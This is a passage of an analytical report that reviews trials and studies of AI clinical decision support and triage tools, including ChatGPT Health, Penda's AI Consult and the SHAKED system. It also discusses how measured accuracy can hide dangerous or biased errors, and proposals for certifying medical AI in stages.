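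A lung pathology trial had a much better result. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting a wrong answer from the AI made pathologists less accurate in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). The rate is this low partly because the AI was wrong only 120 times. In about one in ten of those cases, adopting its wrong answer made pathologists less accurate.

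The last figure is more useful than the 0.2% for judging how well people catch errors. A hospital could see little automation bias in a trial because its AI is rarely wrong on the trial's cases. If the hospital later used the AI on patients for whom the AI was less accurate, harm would rise even if staff were just as careful.

### How much accuracy improves

Tretow and colleagues pooled 42 studies that compared physicians with and without help from an LLM, covering research up to June 2026. They found that diagnostic accuracy improved with LLM help by 0.22 on the Hedges' *g* scale, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.27. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) summarises the meta-analysis.

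Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread in scores. A value of 0.22 means that the average doctor with an LLM does better than about 59% of doctors without one, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In the GPT-4 diagnosis trial, the researchers expected scores to have a standard deviation of about 16 points, so 0.22 would be roughly 3.5 points, which is well within the trial's confidence interval. The supposedly negative trial is therefore compatible with the positive meta-analysis, and was probably too small to detect the effect.

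The narrow interval around 0.22 makes the benefit look more certain than it is. The effect varied a lot between specialties and models, so the average may be a poor guide for any one hospital. Most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulations. *AI Consilium* cites another review, by Wang and colleagues, which also found that doctors did better with LLMs on average. That review found substantial risks of bias and publication bias. If studies that found no benefit are less likely to be published, the true average is smaller than 0.22.

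One of the less encouraging results comes from the ALLIANCE trial, in which Kremer and colleagues asked 82 physicians from seven hospitals in two countries to diagnose complex rheumatology cases. One group could use Prof. Valmed, a certified LLM system for diagnostic support, and the other used conventional search tools. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the share of correct leading diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% after doctors in the AI group consulted the system, and from 23.3% to 35.0% in the other group.

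The comparison with the second group shows that the doctors needed some way of looking things up, and that a search engine helped them as much as AI did. Without that group, the increase in accuracy, by half, would have looked like a striking success for AI. Many doctors already have a search engine, so it is the right standard for judging a product that a hospital would have to buy.

Both groups were still wrong about two-thirds of the time, which suggests that the cases were very hard. The software might help doctors more with ordinary cases, or it might help less because doctors need less support with them.

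For some narrow tasks, a clinician's input may not measurably improve an AI's predictions. Mount Sinai researchers compared how well a machine learning model and more than 500 nurses predicted which emergency patients would need admission, across nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's didn't significantly improve its accuracy, according to *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. This fits the exception Hopkins and Cornelisse allow for well-defined tasks. But predicting admissions only helps a hospital plan its beds, and someone still has to decide what care each patient needs.

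### Time saved, and whether staff keep using the tools

The clearest benefit of AI in the ALLIANCE trial was speed. Doctors with the AI took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others. Yesil Science worries that doctors will merely make confident mistakes faster, and the researchers found signs of over-reliance. But the doctors with AI were about as accurate as the others, so the time saved would be a real gain if they spent it with patients.

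Doctors did not consistently save time with AI support in the GPT-4 trials. They were slower in the management trial. In the diagnosis trial they were an estimated 82 seconds faster per case, but the confidence interval ranged from 195 seconds faster to 31 seconds slower. The ALLIANCE doctors used a tool built for looking up diagnoses, which may be quicker to use than a general chatbot.

All of these doctors worked at a computer with no other duties. Researchers tested SHAKED, a decision support system that combines several LLMs, under harder conditions in a busy emergency department. For four weeks, doctors in one unit had access to it while a parallel unit worked as usual. The evaluation, published in Nature Medicine in 2026, covered 1,138 patients. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate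 and that the researchers found no adverse events.

Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with SHAKED, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.077). The share of clinicians using the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

Yesil blames fatigue, because each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open the software by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have only about a 12% chance six hours later. However, tiredness within a shift doesn't explain why use fell over four weeks, unless the shifts were getting longer. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have decided that the advice, even when appropriate, rarely added to what they already planned to do.

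Doctors still used SHAKED for some tasks and were more likely to use it for radiology consultations, which suggests that they chose tasks where it seemed worth the effort. A hospital might do better to offer it for a few such tasks than to expect doctors to open it for every patient.

The evaluation provides little evidence on whether SHAKED improved diagnosis. Length of stay depends on beds, scanners and laboratory queues, so better decisions might not change it. The comparison between units is also weaker than a randomised trial. Syfrah (2025) reproduces a registry entry for an LLM study at Rambam hospital in Haifa that closely matches SHAKED's design, with two emergency wings and length of stay as the main outcome. The entry lists that study as observational. If it describes SHAKED, differences between the two wings' patients or staff could have hidden a real effect or produced a false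 one.

Researchers have mostly tested older kinds of AI in working emergency departments. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, found that the most common algorithm was the random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, and that language models were rare.

Andrew Taylor and colleagues studied one of these older systems, which advises triage nurses. It uses information that nurses collect on arrival, including age, vital signs, main complaint and existing medical problems, to estimate the chances that the patient will need critical care, emergency surgery or admission. It then converts those estimates into a recommended urgency level from 1 to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation with a short explanation and can overrule it. The nurse suspected that Ruth had only a chest infection, but a low oxygen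 reading might have raised Ruth's urgency rating without the tool having to identify the clot.

The researchers compared the 180 days before and after three emergency departments in one American health system began using the tool. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and they attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other factors. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues write in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026) that stays probably fell because nurses assigned 35.4% of patients to the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9%, and the departments could treat many of those patients quickly without a bed.

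This is better evidence of a practical benefit than SHAKED, because the saving is larger and the study covered more than 170,000 visits. But it is a before-and-after study, and the tool was introduced between 2021 and 2023, when the pandemic was changing how emergency departments worked. Statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers measured. A faster department is also safe only if the patients moved to a lower level were less urgent, and the economic evaluation covers time and money, so it doesn't show whether they were.

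The estimate of the tool's financial benefit is uncertain because it depends on an assumption about costs. The hospitals' revenue rose by $15.4 million as they treated more patients. The extra margin was $12.6 million if most of an emergency department's costs are fixed, but only $0.9 million if each visit costs the same amount. The fixed-cost assumption seems more realistic for a department that has to stay open all night, but it makes the tool look far better value. Levin and two co-authors work for Danaher, a diagnostics company.

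### Effects on patients' health

Some of the best evidence about patients comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients without a doctor, provide most of the care in the studies there. A tool called AI Consult uses an OpenAI model to check their notes as they type. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one.

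In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, one of the clinical officers, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose. Njeri thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. Njeri then listened with a stethoscope and heard a sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. The AI only had to prompt Njeri to listen, without hearing the heart or making the diagnosis itself.

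*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an early review of the tool, examined 1,469 records from 2024 and found both benefits and harms. The AI gave actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinician's final notes. In 118 encounters, the clinician's revised draft completely removed a risk to the patient that was in the first draft. If the harms and benefits were about equally serious, the tool did more good than harm. But clinicians kept more than half of the harmful advice, so they were not a very reliable check on the tool.

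*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a later study of 39,849 visits, reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Several of its authors worked for Penda.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial that followed the patients. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics were randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult, which by then ran on GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to more specialised care, a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which clinicians had used the AI.

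Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant. This is an adjusted figure. The AI group actually had slightly more failures, which readers could easily miss. The adjustment reversed the direction because the two groups weren't spread evenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with AI, and at another only 90 of 675 did. If failure rates differ between clinics, the raw totals are misleading. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but a result that changes direction after adjustment is not strong evidence.

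Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. They estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which was an ambitious target for a tool that comments on notes.

The clinicians' notes did improve. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that it rated the diagnosis or the treatment plan as appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI. This is fairly strong evidence that AI Consult improved what clinicians wrote down, but weaker evidence that they treated patients differently, because the software let them copy its suggestions into the record. The trial found no clear change in the correct use of antibiotics for fever or in the treatment of high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons involved few patients.

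The clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases and partly followed it in 573. The panel considered the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 716 cases. Since most of the advice was sound, the usual mistake was probably relying on it too little. Automation bias is the opposite mistake of relying on it too much, and the 67 harmful recommendations from the earlier review show that both can occur together.

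AI Consult cost about four cents per patient, and the typical visit took 11 minutes with or without it. Average spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower with the tool, though that comparison excludes the cost of installing and maintaining it. At four cents per patient, even a small health benefit would make the tool worthwhile.

It isn't clear how far this applies to doctors in a Boston emergency department. Clinical officers have less training and see a wide range of patients, often without specialists to consult, so they might gain more from a second opinion. But Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, which may have left less for the AI to improve.

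Trial co-author Bilal Mateen told NPR that a study would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care. A study could be much smaller where bad outcomes are common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction in failures, a simple trial would need about 22,000 patients if treatment normally failed in 2% of them, but only about 4,000 if it failed in 10%. Randomising clinicians instead of patients would raise both numbers. Emergency patients ill enough for admission might therefore be a better group for testing whether AI advice improves health.

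## What harm can a medical AI do despite high average accuracy?

In January 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York asked ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, how urgently hundreds of imaginary patients needed care. About 81% of its 960 answers met the standard that three physicians had set. But when the physicians would have sent a patient straight to an emergency department, it advised waiting 52% of the time.

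A medical AI can have high average accuracy even if most of its dangerous errors affect the sickest patients or one group of people. It can also score well because developers built it to predict the wrong thing. Clinicians catch some errors, as Penda's clinical officers did with AI Consult, but a person using a chatbot at home usually has nobody to check its advice.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) ran the main test for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* two to four days later. They wrote 30 cases, each in two versions. One version included measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results, and the other gave only symptoms and history.

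They then gave ChatGPT Health 16 variants of each of the 60 vignettes. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, and some added a barrier to care (such as having no insurance) or a remark from someone playing down the symptoms. For each variant, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. The physicians had set the correct levels using published guidelines, and for half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

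| Correct advice | Answers | Acceptable | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 45 (35%) | – | 83 |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 119 (93%) | 8 | 1 |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 123 (77%) | 2 | 35 |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 31 (48%) | 33 | – |
| Borderline (two levels acceptable) | 480 | 462 (96%) | 3 | 15 |
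| **Total** | **960** | **780 (81%)** | **46** | **134** |

The 81% score is a very poor measure of safety. A program that ignored the patient and always answered "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" would have scored 63% on this test while missing every clear emergency.

At the other extreme, ChatGPT Health advised a doctor's visit for 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home. It sent none of them to an emergency department, according to Healthcare Brew, so the harm to each would be small. Across millions of users, though, needless appointments would delay care for other people. Including measurements reduced the share of these patients rated too urgent from 95% to 34%.

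The 64 answers about clear emergencies covered only two conditions. ChatGPT Health underestimated an asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin, in five of 32. After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers about these conditions. Including these answers would lower the share of missed emergencies from 52% to 17%, although OpenAI may have updated the model before this second test, on 27 January.

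The Perspective's statement that ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of emergencies is therefore accurate for the main test but easy to overinterpret. Neither 52% nor 17% estimates how often ChatGPT Health would miss a real emergency, because both figures depend on which conditions the researchers chose.

The asthma case shows how the errors happened. A 36-year-old had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. Their oxygen was low, they could exhale at only about 60% of their best rate, and the carbon dioxide in their blood was slightly raised. Raised carbon dioxide during an asthma attack can mean that the patient is tiring and may soon stop breathing adequately. ChatGPT Health identified the raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign but still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, partly because the patient could speak in full sentences.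 It seems to have treated the absence of the most dramatic signs as evidence that the patient could wait.

Something similar may have happened with ketoacidosis. All five errors came from the version with laboratory results, and ChatGPT Health's explanations cited normal potassium and kidney function as reassuring. A patient with ketoacidosis needs emergency treatment even if those results are normal.

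### Crisis alerts

ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user is at high risk of suicide. In tests with seven patients who had suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers. For one patient who had identified a method, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when it also included test results.

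In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), senior author Girish Nadkarni called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", but "erratic" would be a better description. The banner appeared in 17% of answers to patients with active suicidal thoughts and an identified method, 24% of answers to those with active thoughts but no method, and 6% of answers to the patient with passive thoughts, the lowest-risk category. Erratic alerts are still a serious fault, since nobody could rely on the banner appearing when they needed it.

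### Did the test's format cause the errors?

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gave a misleading picture of ChatGPT's performance. OpenAI also told Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, that it welcomed independent research and continually updates the model.

Ramaswamy and colleagues used an unusual format. They told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. When a peer reviewer suggested letting it answer freely, they replied that they had tried no other prompts but needed a standard format to compare the variants. They also argued, plausibly but without testing it, that performance in practice was unlikely to be better because real users' messages would be less complete.

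*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection on six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It used the same asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes, without the 16 variants. With the original prompt, the models underrated 17% of the emergencies. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models reply in prose, the figure rose to 50%. It fell to 21% when the models answered the rewritten messages with a single letter.

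The prose answers were less dangerous than the 50% suggests. Every answer scored as an error told the patient to get seen the same day, often adding that they should go to the emergency department if a symptom or measurement worsened. The scale had no same-day option, so the scorers put these answers in the 24–48 hour category. Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of the prose answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had not yet checked or reported. A real user could reply with that information, but the test ended after one message.

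In an earlier version of the same paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that natural conversation restores the models' performance. They have withdrawn that as a general claim because the models did slightly worse overall when they answered patient-style messages in prose (79% acceptable, compared with 82% for the original prompt).

This is a good reason not to treat 52% as the risk to a typical user. But the format can't be the whole explanation for ChatGPT Health's errors. Given the original prompt and the version of the asthma case with measurements, the six other models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health chose it in three of 16. According to the researchers' log, ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, which may partly explain the difference.

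The correct answer is also in some doubt. A physician who checked the scoring for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't agree that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department, though this is one physician's view against that of three who worked from guidelines. The objection seems more persuasive for the version of the case with only symptoms than for the one with low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide.

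### Compared with what?

Hopkins and Cornelisse's objection, that nobody measured what people would have done without ChatGPT Health, would apply even if everyone accepted that the tool misses 52% of emergencies. Suppose 100 people have an asthma attack like the one in the test, and 48 of them go to an emergency department after consulting it. If only 30 would have gone otherwise, the tool has got 18 more people to emergency care. If 70 would have gone, it has kept 22 at home with the same 52% miss rate.

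The right comparison for the tool depends on the task. For someone deciding alone at home, the comparison would be with their own judgement or a search engine. If a health service used the tool to replace a telephone advice line, it would be with the nurses who answer the calls.

OpenAI has not been very clear about what ChatGPT Health is meant to do. It says the service isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. But according to Ramaswamy and colleagues, OpenAI said at launch that the service helped judge "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". That is close to triage, so Hopkins and Cornelisse were perhaps generous to say that OpenAI hadn't designed it for triage.

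Professionals also make many triage errors. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million American emergency visits in which staff mis-triaged about a third of the most urgent cases. ChatGPT Health's higher error rate can't be compared directly with this one, because it comes from written vignettes of two conditions, while the staff's rate comes from real patients with every kind of emergency. A fair comparison would give nurses the same vignettes.

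### When members of the public supply the information

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, included the kind of comparison that the ChatGPT Health test lacked. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what was wrong and what the person should do. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use, which was usually a search engine. They also gave the chatbots the full scenarios directly. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, reports the results:

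| | Identified the condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 95% | 56% |
| People using a chatbot | 34% | 44% |

People with a chatbot did no better than people without one. They often left out details the chatbot needed, and small changes in the wording of a question could produce very different advice. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* adds that some people misinterpreted the replies and that the chatbots sometimes focused on a single term.

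This is strong evidence that a chatbot's score on complete cases doesn't predict how much it will help the public. If Ruth typed only that her chest ached and she felt breathless, and the chatbot didn't prompt her about travel, she might never mention the flight.

With every detail available, the chatbots named the condition almost every time but chose the right action only 56% of the time. Better communication with users could at best bring them up to that level, unless the chatbots also became better at judging urgency.

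The participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment were acting out a scenario, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it less well. Chatbots could also improve by asking more questions, as MAI-DxO and MIRA do in simulations. Repeating the experiment with a system like those would show whether asking more questions is enough.

### Low accuracy with few missed emergencies

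Average accuracy can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) tested 15 general-purpose chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes at four levels of urgency. The chatbots chose the correct level only 53% of the time, but they underrated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%).

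These chatbots scored much lower on accuracy than ChatGPT Health, which scored 81%, but 97% of their mistakes were overly cautious. Even when they underrated an emergency, they advised the user to seek care within 24 to 48 hours. This shows that accuracy is a poor way to rank systems when some errors are much worse than others. The two tests used different conditions and scoring rules, so they don't show that one product is safer than another.

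Caution can also do harm. If every anxious person with a routine problem got an urgent psychiatric assessment, the people in greatest danger would wait longer. Any two clinicians who rated the same vignette chose the same level only 63% of the time, so some of the chatbots' "errors" were probably defensible.

When the chatbots missed an emergency, their explanations resembled ChatGPT Health's on asthma. They often described severe deterioration but justified a lower level by citing the absence of active suicidal intent or current violence. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 of those answers. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence didn't predict which of its answers to a given vignette were right. Users therefore couldn't protect themselves by acting only on confident advice.

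Every message in the psychiatric test contained all the relevant facts, and the typical message was more than 550 words long. Given what Bean and colleagues found, the chatbots would probably miss more emergencies if people described their own problems.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

Cornelisse cited a health care algorithm that American health systems used to identify patients with complex needs who should get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

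The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and health systems used that as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients.

Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes and heart failure. One sees specialists regularly, and their care costs $12,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments, and their care costs $7,000. If a programme offers extra help to everyone with predicted costs above $10,000, only the first person qualifies. Even if both predictions are exactly right, the second person misses the extra help because they received too little care in the past.

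Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the bias cut the number of Black patients selected for extra help by more than half. Removing it would have raised their share of the places from 17.7% to 46.5%. (The "millions" in Cornelisse's remark refers to all the patients affected by the algorithm, only some of whom missed out on help.)

The developers would have had to compare the algorithm's scores with a direct measure of health to find this problem. Checking its predictions against actual costs would not have revealed it, however many patients they used.

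The algorithm wasn't an LLM, but an LLM could have the same fault if its developers chose the wrong training target. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* reports that emergency staff were 41% more likely to under-triage Black men than white women. A model trained to copy the staff's urgency ratings could match them perfectly and under-triage Black men just as often. A test that scores models against staff ratings, as the Thessaloniki study did, would not detect this bias.

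### One detail that changes who comes first

In October 2026, Jarrett and colleagues published a UT Southwestern Medical Center study in npj Digital Medicine that avoided that problem by judging AI models against what later happened to patients. They took emergency department records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel and paired patients who seemed equally ill on arrival, with only one patient in each pair later deteriorating. Three open-source LLMs then had to say which patient in each pair should come first (UT Southwestern, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases*, 2026).

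Given only neutral clinical information, all three models did much better than chance at picking the patient who would deteriorate. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked again. They tried 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons, according to Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*.

Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department did harm in every model and at both hospitals. In up to 9.4% of comparisons, it switched the model's choice away from the patient who later deteriorated. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. If Ruth's record listed 17 visits in the past year, a model that would otherwise have put her first might put her behind someone with bronchitis.

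Stigmatising descriptions caused 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful switches than neutral ones. The published examples of the two versions differ in substance, although Alexander describes the versions as different phrasings of the same idea. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Someone who injected heroin that day is in a different medical situation from someone in stable treatment. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of wording and facts, so it can't show how much harm hospitals would prevent just by asking staff to write more respectfully.

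Outcomes are an imperfect standard here because the researchers added the details themselves, so each outcome belonged to a patient who may not have had that history. If frequent visitors are less likely to deteriorate than other patients with the same vital signs, a model that ranked them slightly lower would be following a real pattern, yet the study would count some of its choices as harmful. Comparing patients whose real records contained these details would help settle this. Even so, a psychiatric history is a bad reason to move someone down the queue when the clinical facts would otherwise put them ahead, and the models did this often enough to matter in a busy department.

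Remarks that should have mattered little also changed ChatGPT Health's answers. In borderline cases, the share of answers that shifted to a different triage level rose from 3% to 13% when the case included a comment such as someone playing down the symptoms. These comments had no clear effect on under-triage in cases with one correct answer, which makes sense because a stray remark should matter most when the decision is close.

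### Mixed evidence on race

Jarrett and colleagues found no consistent harm from adding a patient's race, language or insurance status. The data on ChatGPT Health are too weak to support Ranji's conclusion that it didn't show the biases other studies have found. In cases that clearly needed care within 48 hours, ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency for 19 of 112 Black patients and 16 of 112 white patients. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.5 to 7.5, so the data are compatible with either no difference or a very large one. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged this in their reply to the reviewers.

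*Disparity Laundering* (2026) found that teams of AI agents allocated urgent care unequally across Beth Israel emergency cases that were identical apart from a label for race or sex. A panel of agents, like the one in MAI-DxO, can therefore agree on an unfair answer. According to the study, over-triaging a group doesn't benefit its members, because it exposes them to unnecessary treatment and uses up capacity that others need.

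These findings are compatible. Jarrett and colleagues found that the effects varied a lot by model, so a hospital can't assume that a result for one system applies to the system it plans to buy.

### How an average hides a group

A small example shows why a hospital needs separate figures for separate groups. Suppose an AI assesses 1,000 patients, 100 of whom speak little English, and the developer then releases an update:

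| | 900 fluent English speakers | 100 other patients | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before the update | 855 (95%) | 65 (65%) | 920 (92.0%) |
| Correct after the update | 873 (97%) | 55 (55%) | 928 (92.8%) |

Before the update, the AI is wrong for 8% of all patients but 35% of those who speak little English. The update lowers the overall error rate but raises it for that smaller group. A hospital that looked only at the overall rate would install the update.

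Clinicians who check the advice would reduce the harm, but probably not remove it. In the early review, Penda's clinicians kept 58% of the harmful advice. If clinicians let through the same share of errors here, the error rates before the update would fall from 5% to about 3% for fluent speakers and from 35% to about 20% for the others.

That calculation assumes that clinicians are equally good at spotting errors in both groups. They may be worse at it when they share the AI's bias. A nurse who already suspects that a frequent visitor isn't seriously ill has little reason to question a model that ranks the patient low. The automation bias trial described earlier didn't test this, because its errors weren't concentrated in one kind of patient.

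Researchers could study biased AI advice by adapting the design of *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence*. In January 2021, 22 physicians at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan read 16 vignettes, and half of the physicians also saw an AI's ten most likely diagnoses. The AI's list omitted the correct diagnosis in eight of the vignettes. A new study could make the list wrong mainly for patients from one group, then measure whether doctors' accuracy fell further for that group than for other patients.

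Most research on AI triage doesn't measure differences in error rates between patient groups. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and found that their results on equity were projected from assumptions rather than observed. The o1 emergency study has no subgroup analysis either. If a tenth of patients belonged to a group with a 10% error rate and everyone else had a 5% error rate, a study would need roughly 2,000 to 3,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

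## What should AI have to prove before it works with less supervision?

An AI system should have to show that it does one defined task safely, on real patients and with the staff who will use it, before it works with less supervision. Several proposals for overseeing medical AI include a similar requirement and use stages modeled on a doctor's training. American rules don't yet require such proof. Software that suggests diagnoses to doctors can reach hospitals without review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Utah has agreed to let two companies' software prescribe certain drugs, with doctors eventually checking only a sample.

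### Certification in stages

Hopkins and Cornelisse describe a proposal to certify medical AI in stages. A system would start as a knowledge assistant, move on to supervised practice and possibly gain wider autonomy. The proposal probably comes from Rajpurkar and Topol's *A clinical certification pathway for generalist medical AI systems* (The Lancet, 2025).

The stages differ in who would catch a mistake. A knowledge assistant might tell a doctor which signs suggest a clot in the lung, and the doctor would work out whether they apply to Ruth. In supervised practice, the system might read Ruth's record and recommend a scan, but a clinician would have to approve it. With wider autonomy, the system would order the scan itself, and a person might review the decision later or not at all.

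Each move to less supervision needs a different kind of evidence. A knowledge assistant has to give correct, current answers and indicate when the evidence is unsettled. For supervised practice, clinicians who use the system should make better decisions than those who don't, even counting the times it misleads them. To justify autonomy, a developer would have to show that the clinician's check adds too little to be worth keeping. The need to test this is another reason for trials to include the AI-only group that Cornelisse wants.

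Supervised use can provide some of the evidence needed if someone records what the supervisors change. Suppose doctors overrule 40 of 2,000 recommendations, and independent reviewers later decide that the doctors were right in 30 cases and wrong in 10. The doctors would have prevented 30 errors and caused 10. Whether that justifies checking all 2,000 recommendations depends on how serious the 30 errors were.

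A system should move down a stage when the evidence for it no longer applies, for example because the developer has replaced the model, the hospital has begun treating different patients, or staff have started using the system for something else. It should also move down if its errors increase. In either case, no one should first have to prove that a patient was harmed.

### Why the task comes first

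MedHELM, a set of tests for medical AI led by Stanford researchers, shows how much "medical AI" can cover. It divides the work into five areas:

- clinical decision support, such as suggesting diagnoses or treatments
- writing clinical notes
- communicating with patients and educating them
- helping with medical research
- administration and workflow, such as scheduling

These areas contain 121 tasks. Models generally scored higher on writing notes and communicating with patients than on decision support, so a hospital would learn very little from a certificate for medicine as a whole.

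Even a certificate limited to "triage" would be too broad, because it could cover both software that warns a nurse about a patient in the waiting room and software that tells people they can stay at home. The two might use the same model, but a missed emergency is much more dangerous in the second case because nobody is watching the patient. A useful certificate would specify the users, the patients, the information the system receives and the actions it may take, and it would require tests of whether the system stays within those limits.

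### Licensing AI like a clinician

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue for a licence like those of doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, they note, but mostly for narrow tasks, and its framework strains to cover models that can do many things. A table from Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a post from the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, sets out how their scheme would work:

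1. The system passes "national board examinations" for defined skills.
2. It completes a "residency", a supervised pilot at accredited health systems.
3. It receives a licence that lists its functions, its patients and its degree of autonomy.
4. Each hospital's AI committee decides which of those functions to allow locally, and can withdraw permission.
5. The developer reruns updated tests every year and reports clinical results.
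6. A digital board investigates complaints and can demand changes, or suspend or revoke the licence.

The local step is one of the scheme's strengths. A model that did well on Boston's patients would still have to satisfy a hospital in another city, and that hospital could refuse it for one function without banning it altogether.

Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard have proposed an oversight framework modelled on how society assures the competence of clinicians, with certification exams, expert supervision and repeated assessment. Google develops medical AI, so Patel has an interest in how the tests are designed. According to Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, they argue that nobody could test every possible interaction with a generative model before approval. They leave open who would run the system, which could be the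 FDA or a new public-private board with the power to certify and decertify. Bressman and colleagues are more specific about hospitals' powers and liability, which makes their proposal easier both to criticise and to put into practice.

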